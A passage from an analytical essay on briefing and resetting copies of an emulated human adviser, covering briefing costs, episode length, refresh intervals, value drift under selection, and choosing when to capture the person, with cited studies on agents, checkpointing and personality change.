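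More background does not always help. Programmers often give coding agents a file of project instructions to read at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that these files did not significantly improve performance, even though the agents followed them and did more testing and exploring as a result. The evidence on efficiency is mixed, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which such files made agents more efficient. General background may add little if the reader can find it by looking around. The team's unrecorded choice was very useful to include because nobody could have discovered it that way.

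Hospitals have shown that a briefing can be improved without making it longer. Mistakes made when doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift are a leading cause of serious medical errors. The I-PASS programme trained junior doctors at nine children's hospitals in North America to hand over in a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, what might go wrong and what to do if it does, and a restatement by the incoming doctor.

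*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covers 10,740 admissions. It reports that errors fell by 23 per cent after the program began, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and that preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent. A handover took 2.4 minutes per patient before the program began and 2.5 minutes afterwards.

The study compared each hospital before and after the training, with no separate control group, so something else could have contributed to the improvement. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. But harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if the handovers made the difference. The programme also combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the incoming doctor's restatement. The results are still a fair reason to keep the fifteen-minute check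 in the woman's briefing, because without it a misunderstanding could pass into her own notes and on to her successors.

### Looking things up

The full record can be kept after it has been summarised. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that stores a complete log of events outside the model's working memory, where the model can go back to any part of it. The system keeps the whole log because it is hard to know in advance which details later work will need, and permanently discarding some of them can cause failures. A human copy could use a searchable library in the same way.

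At 20 words per note, a plain list of contents would take a full eight-hour day to read after about 5,700 episodes, which a fast line of copies would reach in two calendar days. An index with several levels works much better. If each page has 50 entries of 20 words, and each entry leads to another page or to a note, four levels can cover more than six million notes. A fast line of copies would need 333 days to write even one million. The copy has to read only four pages of the index, which takes 17 minutes. If she then reads ten full notes, she has spent about an hour in total.

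So the useful share need not fall to zero, at least for work in which any one question depends on only a few earlier results. But some copies would have to spend their episodes sorting a million notes to build the index. That time also counts toward briefing, although it isn't included in any one copy's *b*.

Looking things up also fails when the woman has no reason to search, as with the old drug that she wrongly believes to be safe. The same is true of project history: a copy with an attractive idea may not think to ask whether the idea failed last week. Warnings therefore have to reach her without her asking, either in the summary or through an assistant who reads her draft and compares it with the record. The list of warnings may keep growing, and someone has to decide which of them she sees. (That person then has some influence over what she concludes.)

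An insight that depends on hundreds of notes at once is harder still. A historian who has spent twenty years in an archive may notice that two letters contradict each other because the historian remembers both. A copy that reads ten notes a day will never have hundreds in memory at once, however good the index is. The commenter's argument is strong for this kind of work, and the only solution may be a longer episode.

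### How long an episode should be

In a longer episode, the copy does more work per briefing, but its values also have more time to drift. The table is again based on a two-hour briefing and includes only waking hours. It compares the drift by the end of each episode with the drift by the end of an eight-hour episode, first if values change at random and then if something pushes them steadily in one direction.

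| Episode length | Useful share | Random drift | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 hours | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 88% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 40 hours | 95% | 2.2 | 5 |

Most of the benefit of a longer episode comes early. Going from four hours to eight increases the useful fraction of the copy's running time by half. Going from eight to forty increases it by only about a quarter, and multiplies the drift by between two and five. A forty-hour episode also has to include sleep, and the copy would wake up on the second morning with a day's experience that its successors won't share.

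The operators have to judge how much drift to accept, but a formula can then give the best episode length. Suppose they would give up a fraction *c* of the useful share to make the episode one hour shorter, whatever its length. They then want to maximise 1 − *b*/*T* − *cT*, and the best length is √(*b*/*c*). With a two-hour briefing and *c* at one percentage point, that is about 14 hours. If they worried only a tenth as much about drift, it would be about 45 hours. Nobody has measured drift in an emulated person, so *c* is little better than a guess, and the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

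The work also sets a minimum length for an episode. If a problem takes five hours of unbroken thought and the briefing takes two, a six-hour episode is too short, even though 67 per cent of it is left for work. Operators can't solve this by running two copies in a row, because the second has to rebuild the first one's train of thought from notes.

The operators also can't simply let the episodes grow with the library. If every copy reads every 1,000-word note and the operators want to keep the useful share at 75 per cent, each new note adds 17 minutes to the next episode. After a thousand episodes, an episode lasts 280 waking hours, or several weeks of experience. The commenter makes this point in the second half of the argument, and it is right about any project that nobody can summarise or divide. A copy that has worked for weeks on something it cares about has much more to lose at the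 reset than one that started that morning.

Resets can also become unnecessary. Anthropic added them to one system because the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it detected that it was running out of room for text. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have this habit, and the resets had become "dead weight". If operators learned that an emulated person's values stay stable for a month, daily resets would be unnecessary too. But a slow change in what someone cares about is much harder to notice than a model stopping work early, so operators would have less reason to be confident that they could safely reset less often.

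Shortening the briefing is the safer way to get more work done. In the example where the best run length was 14 hours, cutting the briefing from two hours to one reduces the best length to 10 hours. Each copy then drifts less because it runs for less time, and the useful share of that time rises from 86 to 90 per cent.

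## Briefing one copy and duplicating it

Operators can also brief one copy and start many episodes from it. The woman saved in January 2030 then has to catch up on ten years only once, and any number of her copies can start work already knowing what happened.

For long jobs, the employers Shulman describes would brief one copy and duplicate it, with each duplicate doing a short part of the work. The operators in "Lena" don't do this. One obstacle is that they give the image a false date to keep it calm, and a copy that had studied the technology of the 2060s would soon realize the date was false.

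Programmers already do something similar with language models. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes commands in Anthropic's programming assistant that copy a conversation and leave the original untouched. Another command starts a helper that inherits the whole conversation and adds only its result to the original. A programmer can therefore explain a project once and give several jobs to helpers that already have the explanation.

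### The cost per episode

Suppose the shared briefing takes *B* hours, *N* episodes start from the briefed copy, and each requires another *b* hours of briefing on its own task. The average briefing time per episode is then *B*/*N* + *b* hours.

In the two-hour briefing from the earlier example, ten minutes covered the day's task. If five of the fifteen minutes of checking also concerned the task, *b* is 15 minutes and copies can share the other 105. The average briefing time per episode then falls from 120 minutes to about 25 with ten episodes and 17 with fifty. Adding more episodes reduces it only slightly, because every copy still needs its own 15 minutes.

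Each copy can now spend 97 per cent of its eight-hour day on the task, up from 75 per cent. Operators could use some of that gain to run each copy for less time. In the earlier example where the best episode length was 14 hours, reducing each copy's own briefing to 15 minutes shortens the best length to five hours.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared trained emulations to software. The first copy is expensive and the rest are cheap, so sellers might charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover their training costs.

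The work done by language models can be divided in the same way. *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026) describes a system that reads each document in advance and builds an index of it. One test had 887 questions about 64 documents, or about 14 per document, so indexing averaged 2,209 tokens per question. The system also had to choose the right passages, and that work, like *b*, was repeated in full for every question.

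In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models study the background to a problem before anyone asked a question, and write down whatever might be useful later. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than with a single question. Part of that saving depends on their assumption that a token written while a user waits costs ten times as much as one written in advance.

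The preparation helped most when the questions were easy to predict. On one set of problems, models that could think at length about each question did slightly better without the preparation. Lin and colleagues suspect that distracting material in the prepared notes was the reason. A shared briefing for the woman should therefore stick to what most of her copies will need.

### Five weeks instead of two hours

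Sharing also makes a much longer briefing practical. If the woman spends 200 hours, or five working weeks, catching up, and 1,400 episodes then start from the saved copy, the briefing works out to less than nine minutes per episode.

At an average reading speed, she could read about 2.9 million words in 200 hours, compared with the 7,000 words of world news that fit in the two-hour briefing. She could also spend some of the time practising with new tools, which a short briefing can't replace. The extra time would even help with insights that depend on hundreds of documents at once. If she read the archive before her operators saved her, every later copy would remember it as well as anyone remembers five weeks of reading.

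She would also hear of her father's death less often. If operators make a new briefed copy every four weeks, and each briefing includes twenty minutes of bad news, that adds up to 43 hours over ten years, instead of 1,200 with daily briefings. Operators could also give her several days off after each briefing, because that time would be spread over many episodes.

The moment of saving matters more than it did before. If operators save her late in the evening after ten hours of reading, all 1,400 copies will start work exhausted. The operators could wait until she has slept, or save her often and choose the best save afterwards. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulated workers, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes.

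The main drawback is that her values can also drift during the briefing. By the end of an eight-hour episode, a copy has lived through 208 hours since the capture date, 26 times as long as the episode. Its values will typically have drifted about five times as far as they would in eight hours if they change at random, and 26 times as far if something pushes them steadily in one direction.

All the copies also share any change to her values during those 200 hours. Asking fifty of them the same question and comparing the answers wouldn't reveal it, because all fifty could have changed in the same way. Operators would have to compare them with a fresh copy from the original snapshot. That copy knows much less, so they would need to work out which differences come from the news and which from changed values. But they have only one briefed copy to test before they duplicate it, so they can test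 it thoroughly.

### Layers

Copies working on different projects need much of the same news. An institution could therefore brief one copy on world news, save it, and duplicate it for each project. It could then brief each duplicate on its project, save it, and duplicate it again for particular tasks. Suppose there are five projects, and a copy needs 100 hours of world news and 100 hours of project history to work on any of them. Briefing five copies separately would take 1,000 hours, while briefing one copy on world news and duplicating it before the project briefings would take 600.

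A task needs its own saved copy only if it will take many episodes, since otherwise no other copies would reuse the briefing. If the hospital needs thirty copies to examine different parts of the evidence for its choice between two drugs, they can all start from a saved copy that has already read the patient records.

Knowledge that many copies need and that changes slowly should go in the upper layers, because replacing a layer also means replacing everything built on it. If operators refresh the world layer in June, a project copy made from March's version still believes March's news. A page of corrections can be enough for a while, but eventually the operators have to brief a new copy.

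*KV-LTM* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of language-model assistants, has the same problem. The system saves a model's internal state after it reads each conversation, so the model doesn't have to reread old ones. These states take up more storage than the text, and when developers change the model, it has to process the old conversations again. Taking a new snapshot of the living woman would likewise mean remaking all the briefed copies made from the old one.

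### How often to refresh

A briefed copy starts to go out of date as soon as operators save it. For a while, they can make up for this by adding a short update to each episode, but the update gets longer every day.

Suppose a refresh costs *C* hours, the institution runs *m* episodes a day, and each episode needs *a* extra hours of top-up for every day since the last refresh. If the institution refreshes every *I* days, the refreshes cost *C*/*I* hours per day. The top-up grows from nothing to *aI* hours over that period, so it averages *aI*/2 per episode, or *maI*/2 hours per day for all the episodes together. The total daily cost is

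*C*/*I* + *maI*/2.

Refreshing more often makes the refreshes cost more and the top-ups less. Setting the derivative, −*C*/*I*² + *ma*/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*I* = √(2*C*/(*ma*)).

If a refresh takes 200 hours, there are 50 episodes a day, and each episode needs an extra 0.01 hours (36 seconds) of top-up for every day since the last refresh, the best interval between refreshes is about 28 days. Refreshes and top-ups then take an average of about seven hours a day each, or 17 minutes per episode in total. Without any refresh, each episode would need more than three and a half hours of top-up after a year.

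The exact interval doesn't matter much. Refreshing twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the total by only 25 per cent. Nobody knows *a* for a real person, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four shifts the interval by only a factor of two.

Fast copies need refreshing much more often because later copies have to be told about the work of earlier ones. At a thousand times human speed, a single line of copies runs 3,000 episodes a day. Even if later copies need only ten words about each episode, a day's work adds 30,000 words, or about 2.1 hours of reading. With *C* still at 200 hours, the best interval between refreshes is about six hours. If the woman studies eight hours a day and has the rest of each day off, making the new briefed copy takes 36 minutes of calendar time. The line would finish another 75 episodes in the meantime, so the new copy would need a top-up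 from the start.

Engineers use nearly the same formula when they run a long program on many computers. They save the program's state from time to time, because a breakdown destroys the work since the last save. If saving takes *C* hours and breakdowns occur every μ hours on average, saving after every *W* hours of work wastes about *C*/*W* of the time on saves and another *W*/(2μ) on repeating lost work, since the average breakdown comes halfway between two saves. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues show in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* that the best interval is √(2μ*C*). *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015) gives an example with 64 machines that each fail about once a year. If a save takes two minutes, the engineers should save every three hours.

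The engineers' experience also suggests when not to follow the formula. Computer failures tend to come in clusters, and Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe methods that use one interval for normal times and another for periods of frequent failures. News also comes in clusters, so after an election or the start of a war, operators shouldn't wait for the 28 days to end.

The formula also accounts only for hours. A top-up contains what the operators think a copy needs to know, so it can fail to correct an old belief that has become false. If the operators worry more about confident mistakes than reading time, they should refresh sooner than the formula indicates.

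### From the original or from the last copy

Operators could make each new briefed copy from the original snapshot or from the last briefed copy. She has to catch up on all the years since 2030 again if they start from the original, but starting from the last copy leaves only the news since the previous refresh, which might take ten hours. The table assumes a refresh every four weeks and counts only hours of briefing and work. Its last column includes an eight-hour episode.

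| Starting point for each refresh | Briefing hours per year | Most hours any copy has lived since capture, after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Always the original | 2,600 | 208 |
| The original once a year, otherwise the last copy | 320 | 328 |
| Always the last copy | 130, plus 200 at the start | about 1,500 |

Always building on the last copy takes by far the least briefing, but each copy inherits every change in the ones before it. After ten years, random drift would be about 2.7 times as large as with refreshes from the original, and steady drift about seven times as large. Both would keep growing. Resets were meant to prevent this accumulation, although it is much slower than in someone who is never reset, who would have worked 20,000 hours by then.

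The chain of copies can also carry forward unnoticed errors, a problem engineers know from saving the state of running programs. Some computer faults corrupt data without stopping the program, and if the program saves its state before anyone notices, the saved state is corrupt too. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues point out that keeping several older saves is not enough, because nobody knows which was the last good one. The usual solution is to check the state just before each save. A computer can do this by running the same calculation twice and comparing the results, but there is no equally clear test of whether a person still has the same values.

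Choosing the best copies could make the problem worse. Shulman imagined trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Hanson likewise expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little. Selecting copies this way is a good way to find an excellent worker, but if every generation builds on the last, it can also select for changed values.

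Suppose operators make 1,000 candidates at each refresh and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose also that an attitude, such as willingness to cut corners, changes a little at random in each candidate, and that this change has a correlation of only 0.1 with the score. The best candidate will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the attitude shifts by about 0.32 standard deviations per refresh. After 129 refreshes, or nearly ten years, it has shifted by about 42 standard deviations. Without selection, the random changes would typically have added up to only about 11.

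Operators can get most of the benefit with less risk by selecting the best briefing instead of the best copy. They test which briefing works best, discard all the candidate copies, and give that briefing to a fresh copy of the original. The briefing could still change her values, but the change would not add to those from earlier refreshes.

Refreshing from the original becomes harder over time. The 200 hours have to cover ten years in 2040 and thirty in 2060, so the briefing must become longer or leave more out. A copy that has followed events month by month will know more detail, but it will also remember reports that later turned out to be wrong, which a summary written afterwards could omit.

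Going back to the original once a year seems a sensible compromise. It costs about an eighth as much as going back every four weeks, and drift is at most about 1.6 times as large. If tests showed that her values hardly change during a briefing, operators could go back less often.

### Learning that the copies can't combine

Resets also discard skills. Suppose one of the woman's copies gets unusually good at spotting errors in drug trials, while another learns to explain risks to frightened patients. Operators can save either copy, but they may have no way to combine both skills in one person.

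In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects to Shulman's proposal because allowing only brief copies of one central emulation can result in "greatly reduced innovation". Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge their minds. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise an emulated mind beyond a few limited adjustments.

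The objection is strongest for skills that people can't put into words. A copy that has learned to tell when a patient is hiding something may be unable to explain how, but it can write down a flaw it discovers in a trial for the next briefing. Much of an adviser's work can go into notes, so the loss would probably be smaller for her than for a surgeon.

Shulman could reply that the copies don't need to merge. Operators could keep several specialised templates, all from the same snapshot, and send each task to the right one. They could also brief a whole team together and save its members at the same moment, so the specialists already know how to work together. Hanson expects whole teams of emulated workers to be copied this way.

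In a note added to *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would make it a little easier for them to agree on values. He doubts that the same approach would work across a whole civilisation, but an institution that needs only a few dozen trustworthy advisers doesn't have to settle that question.

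In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies do most of the work. Hanson calls them "spurs". An emulation makes them at the start of a working day, and they end or retire when the day is over. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their work. A worker who remembered everything would have to become roughly two or three times as productive to make up the difference.

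But the emulation that makes the spurs usually goes on living and learning. Hanson expects most emulations to be near their most productive age, which he puts at 50 or more subjective years, and thinks they would become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries. Each day's spurs therefore start with all of the original emulation's recent experience, including any change in its values. This keeps the learning that resets would lose, but gives up the protection resets offer against drift.

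Specialised templates can recover some of that learning without keeping one copy running continuously. If one copy becomes an excellent negotiator after 1,000 hours of practice, operators can put a fresh copy through similar practice, leave out whatever didn't help, and save the result. But if the skill takes all 1,000 hours, on top of a 200-hour briefing, every copy of that negotiator will start work with 1,200 hours of experience since the capture date. Her values will have had six times as long to change as those of a copy that had only the briefing.

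## Choosing when to capture the person

If the woman had learned to negotiate before her capture, every copy would start with the skill and without the drift that 1,000 hours of later practice might cause. This is a reason to delay the capture until she has the experience her work will need. But she will also change in the meantime, and if she is captured at 50, her copies might differ a little from the person people trusted at 35.

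Operators have to choose a period of the person's life, which determines what the copy knows and cares about, and an hour of a particular day, which determines whether it is alert, hungry or upset. They can partly repair a badly chosen hour by letting one copy rest and saving it again, which adds perhaps a day of drift. But they would have to run a copy saved at 35 for fifteen years to give it the experience of a 50-year-old.

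### The hour

A living adviser has good and bad days, which mostly cancel out over time. If her mood varied independently from day to day, its average over 3,650 working days would typically be about a sixtieth as far from normal as her mood on any one day. Copies of one snapshot all begin in the same mood, so their average starting mood over 3,650 episodes is as far from normal as it was in the first episode.

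If a copy starts out irritable, some of that mood will wear off, perhaps within a few hours. But the briefing comes at the start, so she decides how far to believe the operators when her mood is at its worst.

The employers Shulman describes would choose a worker's best moment from many saved copies, but which moment is best depends on the job. A copy saved while she was absorbed in a half-solved equation would be in an excellent state to finish it, but would be poorly prepared to hear that her father has died.

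One person in the 2011 discussion of Gandhi-Einstein was willing to be the scientist, but wanted to be in a good mood at the main reset point and to do some shorter test runs first. Another suggested choosing someone enlightened in the Buddhist sense, who would not be anxious about being reset. A good mood would help a copy cope with bad news every morning. Great excitement might make her agree to things too easily, so a calm mood is probably safer than a joyful one.

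### Consent and waking up as a copy

The first volunteers would have to consent before anyone knows what restarting is like, as the subject of the short story "Lena" did. Later volunteers could talk to existing copies first. That favours waiting, at least until someone has run short trials.

The pseudonymous writer LoadBear, in *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, imagines an emulated man who publishes the terms on which strangers may run him. They must let him contact someone outside, they may not torture him, and agreements he makes while drunk don't count. They also need a running copy's consent to return it to an earlier state, so resetting a copy at the end of each day would require its agreement each time.

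This would be a harder test than asking the woman once before her capture. Each copy starts with a recent memory of agreeing, but by evening she has a day's work and thoughts to lose. Operators could ask each copy in the morning and again in the evening. If many agreed at first and later refused, the original consent would look much less convincing.

LoadBear's character died in 2028, and his memories stop there. Nobody could choose to scan him when he was in a good mood, so he wakes to a prepared script that helps him adjust, and other copies of him keep improving the script. Real operators would have the same problem if scanning required a dead brain. They would have to let the first copy recover, then save it again as a better starting point.

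If scanning were harmless, the people making the copy would have more choice about when to capture the person. A woman who knew that one particular scan would be used might be nervous, so they could scan her every day for several weeks, until she was bored with it, and choose a scan later. She would still be prepared to wake up as a copy, but would no longer be nervous about it.

### Mental abilities at different ages

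No single age is best for everything. *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) draws on online tests of 48,537 people and older results from standard IQ and memory tests. According to an MIT news article about the study, raw processing speed peaked at 18 or 19. Short-term memory improved until about 25 and started to drop at about 35. The ability to judge others' emotions peaked in the 40s or 50s, and vocabulary in the late 60s or early 70s.

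Comparisons between people of different ages also reflect differences between generations. The older IQ data put the vocabulary peak in the late 40s, and the researchers suspect that better education and more jobs involving reading explain the shift. Testing the same people repeatedly avoids much of this problem. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pooled such data on 14,389 adults and found that attention, language and executive function (abilities such as planning and self-control) began to decline in the early 30s, while memory decline became evident only after 50. Individuals varied so much that testing the woman herself would be more useful than knowing her age.

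Slower thinking matters less for an emulation, because a faster computer can make up for it in calendar time. The emulated person would still get slightly less done in each subjective hour, so her values would have slightly more subjective time to drift during the same work. Faster hardware also wouldn't let her keep more things in mind at once.

For an adviser, the abilities that peak late may matter more. *Worried about turning 60?* (Gignac, 2025) describes an index of 16 mental abilities and personality traits that peaks between 55 and 60 and declines from about 65. Conscientiousness peaked at around 65 and emotional stability at around 75, and moral reasoning also seemed to peak in older adulthood. The result depends on how much weight each trait gets. Gignac notes that mathematicians often do their most important work by their mid-thirties, so an institution that wanted one should probably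 capture someone much younger than 55.

### When personality and values settle

Average personality changes slowly in adults. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants. Between the ages of 15 and 90, extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), neuroticism fell by 0.40, and conscientiousness rose by 0.48. The typical change in a year was about 0.02 standard deviations.

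Those are averages, so one person's rise can cancel another's fall. Researchers also measure whether people keep their places relative to one another. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) pooled data on 178,503 people and found that this kind of stability increases through early life, with little sign of a further increase after 25. So in terms of personality, a 45-year-old isn't clearly a safer choice than a 25-year-old.

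Values seem to settle later. Most of the research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's four broad groups of values: concern for others (self-transcendence), success and power (self-enhancement), security and tradition (conservation), and novelty and independence (openness to change). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a German national survey that ran from 1990 to 2016, with 7,833 people who were about 21 at the start. Most change came between the mid-20s and the mid-30s, and average values had levelled off by the late 40s.

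Among those without tertiary education, openness to change and self-enhancement each fell by about 0.7 of their 1990 standard deviations. Conservation rose by about 0.6 and self-transcendence by 0.3. But the survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy relationship, so part of its rise may reflect people starting families. *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which compared people aged 18 to 75, found that all four values changed in the same directions.

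People's rankings relative to one another on these values also became more stable with age. For self-transcendence, the correlation between one survey and the next rose from 0.35 in the early 20s to 0.56 in the mid-40s, and for conservation it rose from 0.46 to 0.72. Short questionnaires are noisy, so people's real values are probably more stable than these correlations indicate.

Smallenbroek and colleagues also followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, starting at about 28. The correlation for self-transcendence rose to 0.69 in their early 30s and then fell to 0.48 by their mid-40s, so their values didn't become steadily more stable. The sample is small, but someone chosen for exceptional concern for others may have more in common with these activists than with the average German. Assuming that such a person's ideals are settled by 45 would be risky.

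Capturing a person in their teens looks like a bad idea for most purposes. Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, found that values correlated at only 0.30 to 0.56 over three years. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, followed 7,126 children and adolescents and found that values changed more in those whose values were less coherent to begin with, for example because they rated opposing values as equally important. Operators could look for such conflicts in a candidate, although nobody knows whether they predict change as well in adults.

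There is little evidence on how adults' values change over long periods. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* found only two earlier studies that took a true lifespan approach, one of them the German work. People in these studies also mostly stayed in familiar surroundings. A copy wakes up in a computer ten years later, so values that were stable in ordinary life may be less stable there.

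People can also change while they gain expertise. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that, over six years of training, students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations and their conscientiousness fell by 0.25. The correlation between their traits at the beginning and the end averaged 0.56. The students were also growing up, so the training may not have caused all of this. Still, an institution that picks a first-year student for her character but waits to capture her until she is a doctor will get a noticeably different person.

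Major events are another reason to be careful about timing. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found that values changed by about 0.33 standard deviations on average, but results differed greatly between studies. Conservation values changed by 0.94 standard deviations after war or terrorist attacks, though that estimate comes from only three samples.

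These figures may overstate how much events change people's values. Pop and David found increases in all four groups of values, although a rise in one should tend to go with a fall in its opposite. If the analysis ignored the direction of some changes, random error would have counted as change and made the estimates too high. The passage of time alone was also associated with changes of 0.28 to 0.46, about as large as those after most events. Even so, operators should avoid capturing someone just after a disaster, especially since a snapshot would make a temporary change in values permanent. Daniel and colleagues point out that such changes can be short-lived.

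### Two weeks apart

Even without a major event, people don't always answer the same way twice. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults the same questions two weeks apart. People repeated their earlier answer 79.5 per cent of the time on 150 questions from a large social survey about subjects such as politics, religion and family. Guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time.

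Personality scores were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.95. In games with real money, people's choices differed between two rounds by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing that everyone would make the average choice gave an average error of 0.28. But the correlation between the rounds was 0.90, which suggests steadier behaviour, so it is hard to say how stable the choices were.

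Park and colleagues also built an imitation of each participant from a two-hour interview and answers to other survey questions. It matched 72.8 per cent of the person's answers. By this measure, replacing someone with the imitation changed only slightly more answers than waiting two weeks did. This is much better than the weak correlations in the earlier survey studies of imitations. On the money games, though, Park's imitations did no better than guessing the average.

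Suppose that each question had two possible answers, and that on any given day a person gave her usual answer to each with the same probability. To agree with herself 79.5 per cent of the time, she would have to give her usual answer on about 88 per cent of days. A single snapshot would preserve an unusual answer to about 12 per cent of the questions. A majority vote among five snapshots from independent days would reduce that to 1.3 per cent. Five copies of the same snapshot wouldn't help if the unusual answers came from her state at capture.

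In reality, most of her answers are probably firm and a few are close to a coin toss. A vote can't settle the close ones, but operators could identify them by looking at where the snapshots disagree. Some of the changed answers also come from misreading a question or hesitating between two options, and copies of a single snapshot might vary in the same way. Using snapshots from several days therefore probably helps less than this calculation suggests.

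### Preparing for capture

The woman can practise the skills a copy needs before she is captured. She could avoid the news for a month, take a two-hour briefing, work for the rest of the day, and then list what the briefing should have included. To practise leaving notes, she could hand a half-finished problem to a colleague every evening, or return to one of her own after several months, when she has forgotten most of it. Ought's volunteers needed several attempts to learn to leave notes.

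She needs to practise only once for every copy to benefit. If the practice shortens the daily briefing by ten minutes, it saves about 600 hours over ten years.

Besides how to break bad news, her instructions to herself could cover which requests she would refuse and what a copy should do if it disagrees with an earlier copy. If she writes them shortly before the capture, her copies will remember the instructions and the reasons for them. That also makes it harder for anyone to alter the text without a copy noticing.

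Too much preparation could change the values it was supposed to preserve. In Pop and David's analysis, deliberate interventions changed self-transcendence and self-enhancement values by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than most life events did. Months of practice at accepting resets calmly might make the person more accepting of authority in general. Operators should therefore save a snapshot before preparation begins. LoadBear's character keeps his untrained state for a similar reason, since it should always be possible to train a copy later but the training can't be reversed.

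### Picking a moment by trial

Operators with snapshots from twenty different days could start a copy from each, give them all the same test, and keep the one that scores highest. That copy will probably be better than average, but by less than its score suggests, because the top scorer has usually been lucky as well as good.

A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. The best of twenty scores is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If the reliability is 0.5, only half of that lead, about 0.9 standard deviations, is real. The table also shows what happens if operators test each moment four times and average the results, or test more moments. All leads are in standard deviations of a single test score.

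| Moments tested | Tests of each | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Testing eighty moments once each takes as many tests as testing twenty moments four times each, and the real gain is about the same. But it requires four times as many captures and leads operators to overestimate the chosen moment by much more. Repeated tests are also easier with copies than with living people, because each test can use a fresh copy that isn't tired and hasn't practised on the previous test.

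A reliability of 0.5 may be optimistic. Two ordinary mornings in the same person's life probably differ much less than two people do, so chance would explain more of the variation. With a reliability of 0.1, the real lead of the best of twenty would be only about 0.2. Operators might do almost as well by picking any morning when she had slept properly and nothing was wrong.

The choice of test matters more than the number of moments. Suppose the score correlates at 0.3 with how deferential she is that day, perhaps because examiners prefer copies that don't argue. The highest-scoring of twenty moments would then typically come from a day when she was more deferential than on about 70 per cent of her days. If operators selected for willingness to obey, and could measure it perfectly, every copy would typically start from a day when she was more obedient than on about 97 per cent of them.

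This should worry an institution that wants a trustworthy supervisor, since she may need to refuse an improper order. The test could include orders that she ought to refuse. Operators could also look for a morning when she is unusually alert but gives her most typical answers to questions about right and wrong.

The same problem arises over longer periods. She might accept the arrangement at 35 and, after more thought, reject it at 45. Operators who keep whichever snapshot accepts are choosing between two sets of values, even if they think of it as checking for consent.

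### One snapshot or several

A single early snapshot is the simplest arrangement, and everyone knows whose values they are getting. But any mistake in choosing the moment is permanent, and the snapshot may preserve an unusual mood or an opinion the person was about to give up.

Capturing the woman again periodically keeps the briefings short for as long as she is alive and well. If she is captured again in 2040, she will also have had years to get used to her father's death, but her values may have moved a long way. In ten years she will have been awake for about 58,000 hours, while a copy that gets a 200-hour briefing and then runs for an eight-hour episode will have lived 208. If values drifted at the same rate in both, hers would typically have moved about 17 times as far if the drift were random and 280 times as far if it were steady. Her friends and familiar surroundings might keep her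 steadier than a copy, so the real difference could be much smaller.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three possible causes of value change that Schwartz identified: events in society such as wars and pandemics, physical decline with age, and personal events such as marriage or retirement. The project could add a fourth cause. If her copies had become powerful, anyone who wanted to influence them could spend years befriending, flattering or threatening the living woman before her next capture. An old snapshot in a safe is at least not exposed to that pressure.

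If operators keep several dated snapshots, they don't have to trust the newest one. They could brief the 2030 and 2035 versions up to 2040, then ask them and the 2040 version the same questions. This takes more briefing, but it would help operators see when she changed and whether the change was gradual.

Operators would have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. If people change about 20 per cent of their answers over two weeks, a disagreement of 25 per cent between the 2030 and 2040 versions would be weak evidence of changed values. With 150 questions, that five-point difference could easily be chance, and operators would need more than 300 questions to be reasonably confident that it wasn't. They could estimate the person's own inconsistency by taking two snapshots two weeks apart at each date.

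Newer copies could also help brief the oldest one. A copy from 2040 remembers what she believed in 2030 and which changes surprised her most, so she might write a better briefing than a stranger could. She would probably also explain why she had changed her mind about other things, and her 2030 self might find her unusually persuasive.

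## Writing new knowledge directly into the snapshot

Every method so far depends on somebody telling the woman what she missed. Operators might instead alter the saved state so that each copy wakes already knowing that it is 2040, who runs the country, and that the older drug damages the heart.

Besides saving time, a direct edit would avoid the drift that a 200-hour briefing allows, because it would take no subjective time. It could also correct beliefs that she has no reason to question, such as her trust in the older drug. But nobody knows how to do this to a brain. Developers routinely do it to language models, and the changes often spread well beyond the facts they meant to change.

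### What an edit would take

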